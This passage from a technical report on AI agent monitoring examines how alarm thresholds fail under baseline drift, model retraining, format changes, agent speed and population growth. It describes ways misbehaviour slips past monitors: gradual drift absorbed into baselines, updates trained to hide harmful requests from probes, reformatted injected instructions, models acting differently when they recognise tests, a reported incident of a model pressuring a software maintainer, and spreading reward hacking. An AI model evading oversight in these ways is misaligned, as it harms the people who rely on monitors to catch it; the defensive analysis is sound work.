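Two other parts of the system have the same weakness. The norms share an alert budget, so when violations of two norms spike together, the monitor issues an alert for one and can raise the threshold for the other. An incident that breaks several norms at once could therefore make the monitor less sensitive to some of them. The system's emergency mode, which freezes the agents' learning and calls in a human operator, ends when the share of interactions with violations falls below its seven-day moving average. If violations normally affect 1% of interactions but have affected 10% for a week, a dip to 9% would end the emergency.

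The experiments provide little evidence about the threshold rule. Across 87,480 simulated runs with agents trained by reinforcement learning, the full system reduced violations in 96% of the settings, by a median of 11.9%. Most of the reduction came from the component that overrides the agents' choices. In a game with 50 agents sharing a resource, the share of violating actions was 75.4% without the system, 75.4% with the detector alone and 62.6% with the full system. A detector that only raises alarms can't be expected to change the agents' behaviour, so this result isn't evidence against it. However, the overall gains don't support the threshold rule. Alqithami reports a median detection delay of 71 steps after some agents turned hostile, although another passage in the paper gives nine.

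A safer rule would hold the false alarm rate constant instead of the total alarm rate. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) recommends CUSUM limits that change over time, usually set by simulating how the chart behaves when nothing is wrong. Live misbehaviour cannot raise these limits as long as the simulations use only acceptable behaviour. The company could get a similar effect by adjusting its threshold only in response to alarms that reviewers had found to be false. However, reviewers who mistakenly dismissed real alarms, for example because they were rushed, would still push the threshold up.

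### Limiting how far the baseline can move

A company whose agents learn will probably need a moving baseline for some of its scores. Several precautions can limit what such a baseline hides, but none removes the trade-off. Support for these precautions comes mostly from reasoning, with little experimental evidence.

One option is to run a fixed and a moving baseline together. The moving baseline detects sudden changes, and the fixed one measures the total change since it was set. If only the fixed baseline raises an alarm, either the agents have changed gradually or the moving window now contains only data from after an earlier shift. A person then has to find out whether the change is legitimate. After the agents have learned something new, the fixed baseline may raise an alarm at every check, and reviewers will soon ignore it. The alarm works better as a prompt for a single investigation,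 after which the company either corrects the agents or approves a new fixed baseline.

Helm and colleagues suggest a different pair, a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM chart, both with moving baselines. One chart may catch a change that the other misses, so they say the combination "may narrow" the ways to evade detection. They did not test the combination, and it would miss very slow change because both baselines drop old behaviour.

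A fixed limit causes fewer false alarms if it applies to harm rather than to change. In GLIDE, the user chooses in advance the worst error rate they would tolerate, and the actual rate is estimated from fresh samples that people label each week or so. However much agents change their methods, they don't trigger an alarm as long as their error rate stays acceptable. Because the limit doesn't move, a slow deterioration can't come to be treated as normal.

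This only works for harm that people can recognise and that is common enough to appear in the samples. At the company's base rate of 0.2%, a weekly sample of 200 runs would contain a harmful run less than half the time. GLIDE's standard method also averages over the monitor's whole history, so it is slow to raise an alarm after a long period with few errors. If the limit is 2% and the error rate rises to 5% after 50 weeks at 1%, the average would take 17 weeks to pass the limit, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. An average of the latest ten weeks would take three weeks to pass it.

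**A cap on total movement** lets the baseline follow the agents, but only within a set distance of the last approved version. Suppose 2% of the company's agents waive a fee on a normal day, and the company lets the baseline mean move between 1% and 3% without new approval. If the agents vary independently, a mean of 3% puts the upper alarm limit at about 4.6%. If waivers then rose slowly to 4% and stayed there, the monitor would raise an alarm on about one day in seven. Without a cap, the baseline would follow waivers to 4%, or higher if they kept rising, and alarms would be no more frequent than false alarms are on normal days.

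The cap has to apply to the total distance, because a limit on each step would let small steps add up. An increase of 1% a week would raise an alarm threshold by 68% in a year. The cap should also cover the standard deviation, since more erratic behaviour widens the limits even if the mean stays the same. Capping the threshold itself is the simplest way to cover both. The width of the range should depend on how much harm the company could accept without an alarm. Legitimate learning will eventually reach the cap too, so the company will sometimes have to investigate a harmless change.

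**Human approval of each move** can add information that the score lacks. A reviewer can find out that waivers rose because the company changed its refund policy, or read some of the new cases and discover that customers have learned a phrase that tricks the agents. Approval is only useful if reviewers do this work. A baseline that moves every day would need 365 approvals a year, most of them for tiny changes. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers let most of the dangerous commands through, which suggests that reviewers would grant many of these approvals without checking.

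Combining approval with the cap would be better, so that the baseline updates automatically for small changes and a person decides on the few larger ones during a planned recalibration. The reviewer should compare the proposed baseline with the original as well as the latest one, because a long series of reasonable-looking changes can end far from anything the company would have approved at the start. Keeping scores that raised an alarm out of the moving window until someone has examined them also helps, because it prevents a sudden shift from becoming part of the baseline unnoticed. Slow change would still get in, since it raises no alarm.

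## What retraining does to an unchanged threshold

When the customer-service company moves its agents to a newer model version in March, it leaves its thresholds unchanged. False alarms increase if acceptable runs now score higher. If harmful runs now score lower, the monitor misses more of them, and reviewers can't tell this from their queue.

### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

Suppose one of the company's monitors produces normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. Acceptable runs have a mean score of 0 and harmful runs a mean of 4. A threshold of 3.09 then gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches about 82% of harmful runs. On a day with 49,900 acceptable runs and 100 harmful ones, moving some of the scores by half a standard deviation would have these effects:

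| Change in scores | False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Harmful runs missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 82% | 50 | 18 |
| Acceptable runs score higher | 0.48% | 82% | 240 | 18 |
| All runs score lower | 0.017% | 66% | 8 | 34 |
| Only harmful runs score lower | 0.1% | 66% | 50 | 34 |

Reviewers would notice the 240 false alarms within a day. If all runs scored lower, the monitor would miss nearly twice as many harmful runs, and the only outward sign would be a drop in alarms from 132 to 74 a day. The company could easily conclude from this that the new version behaves better. If only harmful runs scored lower, the total would fall from 132 to 116, and ordinary variation could hide that drop for some time. For an operator with 10 harmful runs in a million, the total would fall from 1,008 to 1,007.

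A company that adjusts thresholds only when reviewers complain will therefore fix those that have become too low but miss those that have become too high. To find the high ones, it has to run known harmful cases through the monitor after each model change.

The same shift multiplies the false positive rate by more when the target rate is lower. If acceptable scores rise by half a standard deviation, a false positive rate of 5% becomes 12.6%, or 2.5 times as high, while a rate of 0.01% becomes 0.064%, more than six times as high. A change in spread can raise the rate as much as a change in the mean. If acceptable scores keep their mean but their standard deviation grows by 20%, a rate of 0.1% becomes 0.5%.

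When all scores fall together, harmful runs still score higher than acceptable ones as often as before. The area under the ROC curve stays at 0.998, so a developer who checks the monitor by that measure would find nothing wrong.

A model change can change a monitor's scores in four ways. The agents' ordinary behaviour may change, or their harmful behaviour may look different. The monitor's inputs, such as activations or logs, may change even when behaviour doesn't. Finally, the agents may act faster or slower.

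### New ways of behaving well or badly

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tested a guardrail for agents that handle email. An agent that retrieves an old message containing an attacker's instructions may copy them into its reply, where the next agent will read them. The guardrail therefore scores how closely each reply matches the messages the agent has retrieved and raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.5 out of 1.

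At the same threshold, the guardrail flagged 36% of GPT-6 Luna's replies and 51% of GPT-6.1 Sol's replies to the same kinds of legitimate request. The difference came from requests to quote a message or reuse it as a template. Sol reproduced the whole text in 93 of 96 such replies and Luna in 30, and every complete reproduction raised an alarm. The model that followed instructions better therefore caused more false alarms. Sol is a separate model, not a new version of Luna, but an upgrade that improved an agent's work could have the same effect.

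The experiment also shows how harmful behaviour can score below a threshold when its form changes. In 19 of 72 attacks on Luna, its reply passed the attacker's procedure to the next two agents, and both carried it out. The guardrail caught 11 of these replies. One of those it missed scored only 0.013 and came from an attack that put the procedure in a new format. If a new model version tended to rephrase such instructions where the old one copied them, harmful replies would score lower and ordinary replies would score the same, as in the last row of the table above.

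Sol never passed the procedure on in a form that the next agents followed, so the guardrail's miss rate for Sol is unknown. A safer model version can likewise produce too few harmful runs for a company to check whether its threshold still works.

### A threshold kept through a model update

Retraining also creates a problem for monitors that read a model's activations, because it can change the activations that the same prompt produces. Shire and Kim (2026) isolated this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests. They then updated the model and gave it the same requests, leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates between public models, two of them on two datasets,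 for a total of 18 comparisons.

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred when the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base model. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, because harmful requests also scored higher.

The one large fall came between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, when the false positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its previous value and detection dropped from 74% to 37%. An operator would have seen far fewer alarms and might have welcomed the change, even though the probe missed more than twice as many harmful requests as before. The area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons.

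Most of these changes came from shifts in the mean and spread of the scores, as in the worked example. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores of harmless requests to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then counted how many would exceed the threshold. In 57 of 63 tests on the later set of updates, this reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. It did so in 17 of the 22 tests where the rate changed substantially, compared with nine when only the mean was adjusted. An operator who checks only whether the average score has moved could therefore miss much of the change in the false positive rate.

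The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect on the false positive rate. Moving from the Llama 3 8B base model to the Llama 3.1 8B base model roughly tripled the rate, even though the two models' activations had a similarity above 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure. What the model learns seems to matter more. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for only 25 steps on different datasets. After training on general instruction data, the false positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 on average across the model's layers. After training on one set of safety data, it was off by a factor of about 10. The safety training had moved the activations of harmless requests further than the general training had, and more in the direction that the probe associates with harm. Training agents to be safer could therefore move a safety monitor's false positive rate away from its target.

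Later stages of training had less effect. Shire and Kim followed OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 through their last training steps, four in total, and each step left the false positive rate between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. However, they set a new threshold before every step, so these results don't show what happens to one threshold over a series of updates, where small changes could add up. In Tulu 3, for example, one step lowered the false positive rate by 22% and the next by about 10%.

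Few experiments keep one threshold through successive versions of a model. The closest is an anonymous study of OLMo 3 and Apertus, summarised by Shire and Kim. It applied probes with a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate to other training stages of the same model. The probes still ranked requests well, but the error rates at the threshold drifted. They drifted less when the update started from a model that had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. A company whose agents move from one finished assistant to the next may therefore see less drift, but it can't assume that such an update is harmless, because the Mistral update that halved detection was of this kind.

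All of these results concern single requests to fairly small open models. None of these studies held a threshold fixed while retraining a population of tool-using agents, and the size of the effect in such populations is unknown.

### When moving the threshold would not be enough

If all runs score lower by the same amount, the scores still separate harmful runs from acceptable ones as well as before, so a new threshold can restore the old error rates. If only one group moves towards the other, as in the other two cases of the worked example, the groups overlap more and no threshold can restore both rates. Real updates can also reduce this separation. Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) tested probes for four purposes, such as detecting harmful requests or private information, on two models and up to twelve updates of each. The area under the ROC curve fell by at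 least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of tests after quantisation (storing a model's weights with less precision to save computing) and in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning.

Duan also compared detection at a 1% false positive rate before and after the updates. The median loss was 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the probe's purpose. Moving the threshold couldn't recover that loss without raising the false positive rate.

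Shire and Kim found less loss of this kind. They reset the threshold using harmless requests in nine comparisons, and detection stayed near or above its old level in seven. In the other two, both after the update of the Mistral 7B base model, it fell by about 5 and 9 percentage points. Duan's results may differ partly because the two studies read the model differently. Shire and Kim mainly report the layer that worked best before the update, and they average activations over many words of the request. Duan weights six layers equally and reads activations only at the end of the request. Retraining may more easily disrupt a probe that depends on a single position.

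Retraining the monitor along with the agents doesn't make the old threshold safe either. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) notes that thresholds on raw scores may change whenever developers retrain a security detector. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) used one recipe to train probes on three families of models. On one family, the probe mostly detected whether an agent had seen malicious instructions, but barely predicted whether it would obey them. On another, the probe predicted obedience fairly well, but tended to score agents that had seen the instructions and stayed safe lower than agents that had seen no attack. The same threshold would therefore mostly flag exposure on the first probe and likely obedience on the second.

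An attacker can also train an update to hide harmful behaviour. Shire and Kim trained updates to conceal one category of harmful request at a time from their probe. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points, even after they reset the threshold using harmless requests. Checks on the scores of harmless requests and on the overall ranking found nothing unusual. Testing the probe on known harmful requests from the same category revealed the problem each time, but Shire and Kim designed that test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker had tried to evade it.

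### Changes in format and logging

A new model version often comes with a new message format, which can change a monitor's scores even if the retraining doesn't. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds a default block of system instructions that Llama 3 8B Instruct lacks. After that update, Shire and Kim's probe flagged harmless but dangerous-sounding requests about five times as often. Shire and Kim couldn't separate the effect of the new format from that of the new weights. An operator can see that the threshold has failed without knowing which was responsible, but needs to know that a change of format can require the same checks as retraining.

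Changes in logging can remove evidence altogether. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) describes a logger for Claude Code that recorded tool calls from the event that follows a successful call. Claude Code uses a separate event for failures, so the logger as first released never recorded a failed command. Modgil later corrected it, and the omission didn't affect the paper's results. But a monitor that counted errors from this log would have found none, however badly the agent was doing. If a new harness starts reporting failures as a separate event, an error-counting monitor that reads only the success event will stop raising alarms on the day of the update.

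Monitors that read an agent's reasoning have the same problem. If the new version writes a two-line summary where the old one wrote a page, a language model that scores the reasoning for signs of bad intent has much less to judge. Scores would probably fall for both acceptable and harmful runs, so an unchanged threshold would produce more misses and fewer alarms.

### When agents act faster or slower

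Some monitors give evidence less weight as it ages. For example, an error may add to an agent's score, which then halves every few minutes. Tuning such a monitor to one model also tunes it to the speed at which that model works.

Modgil tested this with a monitor that gives a coding agent a "frustration" level, which rises with setbacks such as errors. The level's distance above a baseline of 0.1 halves every 150 seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the level is at least 0.7. Modgil took 20 recorded attempts to fix software bugs and replayed them with different pauses between actions. The actions themselves stayed the same, so any difference came from the pace:

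| Seconds between actions | Recordings with an alarm, out of 20 | Median alarms per recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

The pattern depends on whether setbacks raise the frustration level faster than pauses lower it. At the alarm level of 0.7, the frustration level falls by about 0.004 during a 1.5-second pause and by about 0.145 during a one-minute pause. Setbacks add 0.015 to 0.036 per action on average, so the level rises past 0.7 and stays there when pauses are short, but usually falls before it gets near the threshold when they are long. This calculation gives the right order of magnitude for the point where the alarms stop, but it placed that point correctly for only eight of the 20 recordings, because setbacks tend to come in bursts.

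If the company's new model thinks for a minute before each tool call, such a monitor could stop raising alarms while the agents make the same mistakes as before. A much faster model could trigger alarms almost constantly. In five live runs with GPT-5.4 mini, the median pause was 1.5 seconds, well within the range that produces constant alarms. Modgil has since narrowed the conclusion, after a later comparison found that more advanced models in a commercial harness acted more slowly and that their shorter sessions ended before enough evidence had built up. Whether a company gets missed alarms or constant ones therefore depends on both the agents' pace and the length of their sessions.

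For comparison, Modgil ran a CUSUM that counts actions instead of seconds. It added 1 for each error, subtracted 0.1 for every action, and raised an alarm when the total reached at least 1. Its alarms were identical at every speed, which solves the timing problem but doesn't make the threshold a good one. The recordings were only 25 to 59 actions long, and the CUSUM raised about 26 alarms on a typical one, so it was alarming almost constantly.

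Counting actions also makes the monitor sensitive to how an agent divides its work. The company's new version checks the order database twice where the old one checked it once. If the new version makes the same number of mistakes per customer, its errors per action fall, and a CUSUM of this kind would react more slowly.

### Failures without a model change

When a threshold fails after an update, the cause may be a simultaneous change in the agents' work rather than the update itself. In three experiments, thresholds failed even though the models stayed the same and only the tasks or prompts changed.

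*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* reports two thresholds that raised no alarms in calibration but flagged 7.8% and 35.9% of later replies. The two models, Luna and Sol, each had their own threshold, so a change of model was not the cause. The later requests used new wording, and the stored messages had a new layout. An earlier round, in which the calibration and test requests shared the same templates, produced no false alarms. Luna's threshold was also so high that it caught only one of the 19 harmful replies, compared with 11 at the fixed threshold of 0.5.

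Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. On one collection of real prompts, the MTK detector's false positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. On another, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Sampling error from calibrating on only 200 prompts explains some of the excess, but it would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

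The low threshold had also made MTK look better than it was. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreaks across twelve types of attack with the threshold set on curated prompts, but 57% with one set on real users' prompts. For one type of attack, the scores were so tightly bunched that detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If a model change lowers such bunched scores even slightly, a monitor can go from catching every case of an attack to missing nearly all of them, which the smooth curves in the worked example don't show.

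In the test on tool-using agents where Gao found 18.7% false alarms instead of the planned 10%, the agent was the same Qwen model throughout and only the users' tasks differed. The other main monitors had a rate of 20%. At a target of 5%, a monitor of visible text raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe cases overall, but on 14.3% of those in a simulated Slack workspace. All the attacks that the main monitors detected at that target were in the same workspace. There were only 75 safe cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a threshold can have an acceptable average rate and still be unsuitable for some kinds of work.

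A company that wants to know which change caused a failure can run the old and new model versions on the same recent tasks. If only the new version's scores differ from the reference data, the model is the likely cause. If both versions' scores differ, the tasks have probably changed.

### Agents that recognise a test

Before a model change, the company has no record of the new version doing real work, so it may use runs from a test environment to check the old threshold or choose a new one. Those runs can be misleading if the agents behave differently when they think someone is testing them.

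In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters in such tests to find out what they can do. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that when AISI replayed the scenario with other models, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested.

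The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better because they suspect a test. The lower attack rate alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work and in none that it recognises as tests. If the share it recognises rises from 20% to 80% between two versions, the measured attack rate falls from 8% to 2%, even though the model is just as likely as before to attack when it believes the situation is real.

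Agents that behave differently in tests can distort both of the monitor's measured error rates. If agents are more careful in tests, their acceptable runs may score lower there than in real work, so a threshold set from tests will be too low and cause false alarms once the agents go live. The company will soon discover that mistake. A model that recognises most tests will also produce few harmful runs in them, so the company may have to instruct it to misbehave to get enough. Instructed misbehaviour is often more obvious than the real kind, as METR warned about its own test cases, so the measured miss rate may be too low. This error is more serious because nothing would reveal it until somebody found an incident by other means.

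Removing the runs in which an agent suspects a test is difficult because judges can disagree about which runs those are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared two judges' ratings of test awareness in OLMo 3 models at four stages of training. The ratings matched in 86% to 91% of cases for the base models, but in only 37% to 47% after further training. In more than half of the cases after further training where one judge gave the lowest rating, the other gave at least 75 out of 100. The ratings for the base models matched largely because both judges nearly always gave a zero. After correction for chance, agreement was below 0.1 at every stage, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A company that filters its reference data with such a judge could therefore keep or discard most of the runs from a new version depending on which judge it chose.

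## What adding or replacing agents does to an unchanged threshold

A threshold can fail even if every existing agent behaves as before, because the company may have added agents, brought in a different kind, or replaced a varied group with copies of one model.

### False alarms in a growing population

Suppose the customer-service company scores each agent once a day, and 0.1% of well-behaved agents trigger an alarm. With 1,000 agents, the company gets one false alarm a day on average. With 50,000, it gets 50, although neither the threshold nor the false positive rate has changed.

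Whether the company should raise the threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm leads to a review of one agent, and the new agents are as likely to misbehave as the old ones, real alarms grow fifty-fold along with false ones. An alarm is then as likely to be real as before, and the threshold that best balances false alarms against missed misbehavior stays the same, but the company needs fifty times as many reviewers to stay within its alert budget. If any alarm pauses the whole population, growth turns one needless halt a day into one every half hour, and the threshold has to rise.

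To get back to one false alarm a day, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate to 0.002%. If the scores are distributed as in the retraining example, the threshold would rise from 3.09 to 4.11 and detection would fall from 82% to 46%. The company would also need at least 49,999 clean scores instead of 999 to justify the new threshold. Its 50,000 agents produce that many in a day, but scores from a single day are not independent.

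Adding detectors increases false alarms just as adding agents does, so *agentnorm*, a small open-source library for monitoring agents, divides a single false-alarm budget among its five detectors. A company that adds a detector for each new tool without dividing its budget this way will get more false alarms even if the number of agents stays the same.

### Counting agents or measuring their share

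The company might also have an alarm for the whole population that sounds when the monitor flags at least 2% of agents in a day. That takes 10 agents in a population of 500 and 1,000 in a population of 50,000, so in the larger population 999 agents could misbehave in a day without triggering it. If each misbehaving agent wrongly refunded $100, the company would lose $1,000 by the time the alarm sounded in the smaller population and $100,000 in the larger one.

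A threshold set as a fixed count has the opposite problem. An alarm that sounds when the monitor flags 10 agents works well in a population of 500. In a population of 50,000, the monitor wrongly flags about 50 agents on an ordinary day, so the alarm would sound every day.

A third option is to set the limit just above what chance would produce. If false flags are independent and affect 0.1% of agents a day, the company can find the lowest count that chance would reach on fewer than one day in 1,000:

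| | 500 agents | 50,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false flags a day | 0.5 | 50 |
| Alarm at 2% of agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
| Alarm at a count that chance rarely reaches | 5 agents (1%) | 74 agents (0.15%) |

A larger population therefore makes it possible to detect a much smaller share of misbehaving agents, but keeping the threshold at 2% wastes that advantage. But the figure of 74 depends on independence, which is a poor assumption for agents that share a model.

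The right measure also depends on how the harm adds up. A thousand wrong refunds cost the same whether they come from 2% of the agents or all of them, so a cap on total refunds makes sense at any population size. A share is more useful for checking, for example, whether agents in general have started to answer complaints differently. The company could use both and raise an alarm when either passes its limit.

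The share of agents flagged is also only as accurate as the count of agents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their view of their AI agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year. Agents that the monitor doesn't cover can misbehave without affecting either the number flagged or the total.

Some agents exist only briefly. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent did what. If a company splits each agent's work among ten short-lived agents, and only one of the ten misbehaves wherever the original agent did, the share of agents that misbehave falls from 2% to 0.2% with no reduction in harm. Dividing by runs or customers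 served, rather than by the number of agents, would avoid this.

### One threshold for different kinds of agent

The 200 agents for business customers that the company adds in June handle 10,000 runs a day, alongside the original agents' 50,000. Suppose the new agents' acceptable runs have a mean score of 1 instead of 0, because they open more records, and their harmful runs have a mean of 5 instead of 4. All scores still have a standard deviation of 1. The company could keep the old threshold, compute a new one from everyone's runs together (a pooled threshold), or give each kind of agent its own:

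| Threshold | False positive rate, original agents | Detection, original agents | False positive rate, business agents | Detection, business agents | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 1.8% | 97% | 233 |
| Pooled, 3.57 | 0.02% | 67% | 0.5% | 92% | 60 |
| Separate, 3.09 and 4.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 0.1% | 82% | 60 |

The pooled threshold restores the overall false positive rate to 0.1%, but the monitor now misses a third of the original agents' harmful runs instead of a fifth, even though those agents haven't changed. A company that checks only the overall false positive rate would think it had solved the problem. About 51 of the day's 60 false alarms come from the business agents, which make up a sixth of the runs. If 0.2% of each group's runs are harmful, the pooled threshold catches 85 of the day's 120 harmful runs, while separate thresholds catch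 98 with the same number of false alarms.

A new kind of agent can also score lower than the others. If its acceptable and harmful runs had means of −1 and 3, the unchanged threshold would detect only 46% of its harmful runs. It would also almost never raise a false alarm, so reviewers would have no reason to complain.

According to MSSP Alert, a trade publication for companies that run security for many customers, each customer's agents behave differently and generic thresholds create noise. The article includes no measurements and is about a vendor's product that builds separate baselines.

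Separate thresholds need more data. A group of five agents that handle ten customers a day each would take about 20 days to produce the 999 clean runs that a 0.1% threshold requires. Separate thresholds can also let risky work go undetected. If the business agents routinely export whole customer lists, such exports look normal against their own history, and their threshold rises until an export no longer triggers an alarm. Setting the same fixed limit on especially dangerous actions for every agent would prevent this.

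### Agents with no history

**Partial pooling** bases a new kind of agent's threshold on the other agents' behaviour at first, and increasingly on its own as its runs accumulate. Suppose the mean scores of the company's existing kinds of agent vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and run scores within each kind vary with a standard deviation of 1. After n acceptable runs with an average score of x, the best estimate of the new kind's mean is nx/(n + 4). The 4 is the variance within kinds divided by the variance between them (1/0.25), so the other agents' history counts for as much as four runs of the new kind.

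For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is this estimate plus 3.09 × √(1 + 1/(n + 4)). The square root allows for both the variation between runs and the remaining uncertainty about the mean. For the business agents, assuming that their observed average is exactly 1, this gives:

| Acceptable runs observed | Threshold | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.46 | 0.7% |
| 12 | 3.94 | 0.17% |
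| 100 | 4.07 | 0.11% |

Twelve runs bring the threshold most of the way to the correct value of 4.09. An empirical quantile from the same 12 runs would be useless for a target of 0.1%. The method can work with so few runs because it assumes that the scores are normal, that their spread is already known and that the new agents resemble the earlier ones about as much as those agents resemble each other. The last assumption may fail if the new agents have a tool that no earlier agent had.

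*agentnorm* includes a measurement of what can happen without any such provision. Its developers applied detectors that they had fitted to one population to a real agent that the detectors had never seen, and every benign run raised an alarm. The detector for unfamiliar tools flagged 100% of runs because all the agent's tools were new to it. A detector for unusual numbers of tool calls flagged 54%. The other three raised no false alarms, so the answer for a new agent may be different for each score:

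- For the amount of data returned, the sequence of calls and the choice of tools, the library now pools the new agent with the others.
- For access to another customer's records, it needs no history, because it can check what the agent is entitled to see.
- For the number of calls in a run, it raises no alarm until it has enough data. A sorting agent may make three calls and a reporting agent forty, so neither is a guide to the other.

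After this change, the same runs raised no alarms, but new agents escaped some checks. In simulated data, the library caught extra or repeated calls in at least about 99% of runs when it knew the agent, but in none of 1,000 runs when the agent's version was new. The test with a real agent covered only tens of runs from one deployment, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

The library treats each new version of an agent as a new agent, and its documentation describes weekly version changes as normal. A small group that needs 20 days of data would then never have enough to get full checks. Anyone able to register new agents could also repeatedly exploit the period before full checks begin. Until a new agent has enough history, the company could limit what it can do and have people read a sample of its first runs. A customer-service agent that can't yet issue refunds above $50 needs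 less monitoring than one that can.

### Agents that share a model

Suppose the company replaces agents from several suppliers with 1,000 copies of one model. Each agent's score keeps the same mean and standard deviation s, but the agents now tend to score high or low on the same days. If r is the correlation between any two agents' scores, the variance of the average score of N agents is

s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

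The second term shrinks as the company adds agents, while the first does not. With independent agents, r is 0 and the standard deviation of the average is s/√N, or 0.032s for 1,000 agents. A company that set its upper limit three of those standard deviations above the mean, and left it there, would get these results:

| Correlation between agents | Standard deviation of the average | Share of days above the limit |
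|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032s | 0.13% |
| 0.001 | 0.045s | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.105s | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.226s | 34% |

At a correlation of 0.05, the average exceeds the limit on about a third of days when nothing is wrong. If the company also had a lower limit, the average would fall outside the range on two thirds of those days. Checking agents individually would reveal no change. To restore the old false alarm rate, the company would have to set the limit seven times as far above the expected average, and it would then miss the small shared shifts that are a main reason for monitoring the population.

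Going from 1,000 to 50,000 agents would cut the standard deviation of the average to a seventh if the agents were independent, but would reduce it by only about 1% at a correlation of 0.05. A company that assumed independence and narrowed its limits as the population grew would therefore have false alarms on nearly half of all days. The limit of 74 flagged agents also depends on independence. If the flags of 50,000 agents have a correlation of just 0.001, the number of false flags still averages 50 a day, but they come in bursts. The standard deviation of the daily count rises from 7 to about 50, and counts above 74 become common.

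The correlation between agents running the same model depends on the task. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70. With N = 10 and r = 0.70, an equivalent form of the variance formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), shows that the copies carried as much information as about 1.4 independent agents. This number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 when the researchers varied the number of copies from 5 to 40.

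Those copies all answered the same questions, some harder than others, whereas customer-service agents mostly deal with different customers, so the agents' daily scores should be much less correlated. The correlation would rise if a price change led customers to bring hundreds of agents the same complaint. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt or unusual case can make all agents with the same base model fail at once. The correlation measured on ordinary days may be a poor guide to how correlated the scores are on such a day.

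Training can raise the correlation between the errors of a model's copies without much effect on accuracy. Begin and colleagues studied a version of the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while accuracy rose only from 64% to 67%. A company that compared the two versions by accuracy would see almost no difference, even though its limits for the population average might need to change.

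Using different models reduces the problem. In the same experiments, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that neither more agents nor more varied prompts can remove an error that all copies share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are correlated even across different models, and more strongly for larger models and those from the same developer.

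Any such figure also depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent agents. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree because they share a flaw or because some questions are hard for everyone, and that the choice of baseline determines how much agreement counts as excess. This choice matters less for setting a limit, since the daily average moves whether the agents share a flaw or the day's tasks are hard. The company can skip the formula and calculate the standard deviation directly from past daily averages, which already reflect the correlation. With four weeks of averages, the typical error in that standard deviation is about 14%. After the company replaces its agents, it has no past averages for the new ones, so it should start with a wide limit and rely more on scores of individual runs.

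### Cheating that spreads between agents

Harmful acts may also be correlated, because agents can learn them from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one wrong test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test.

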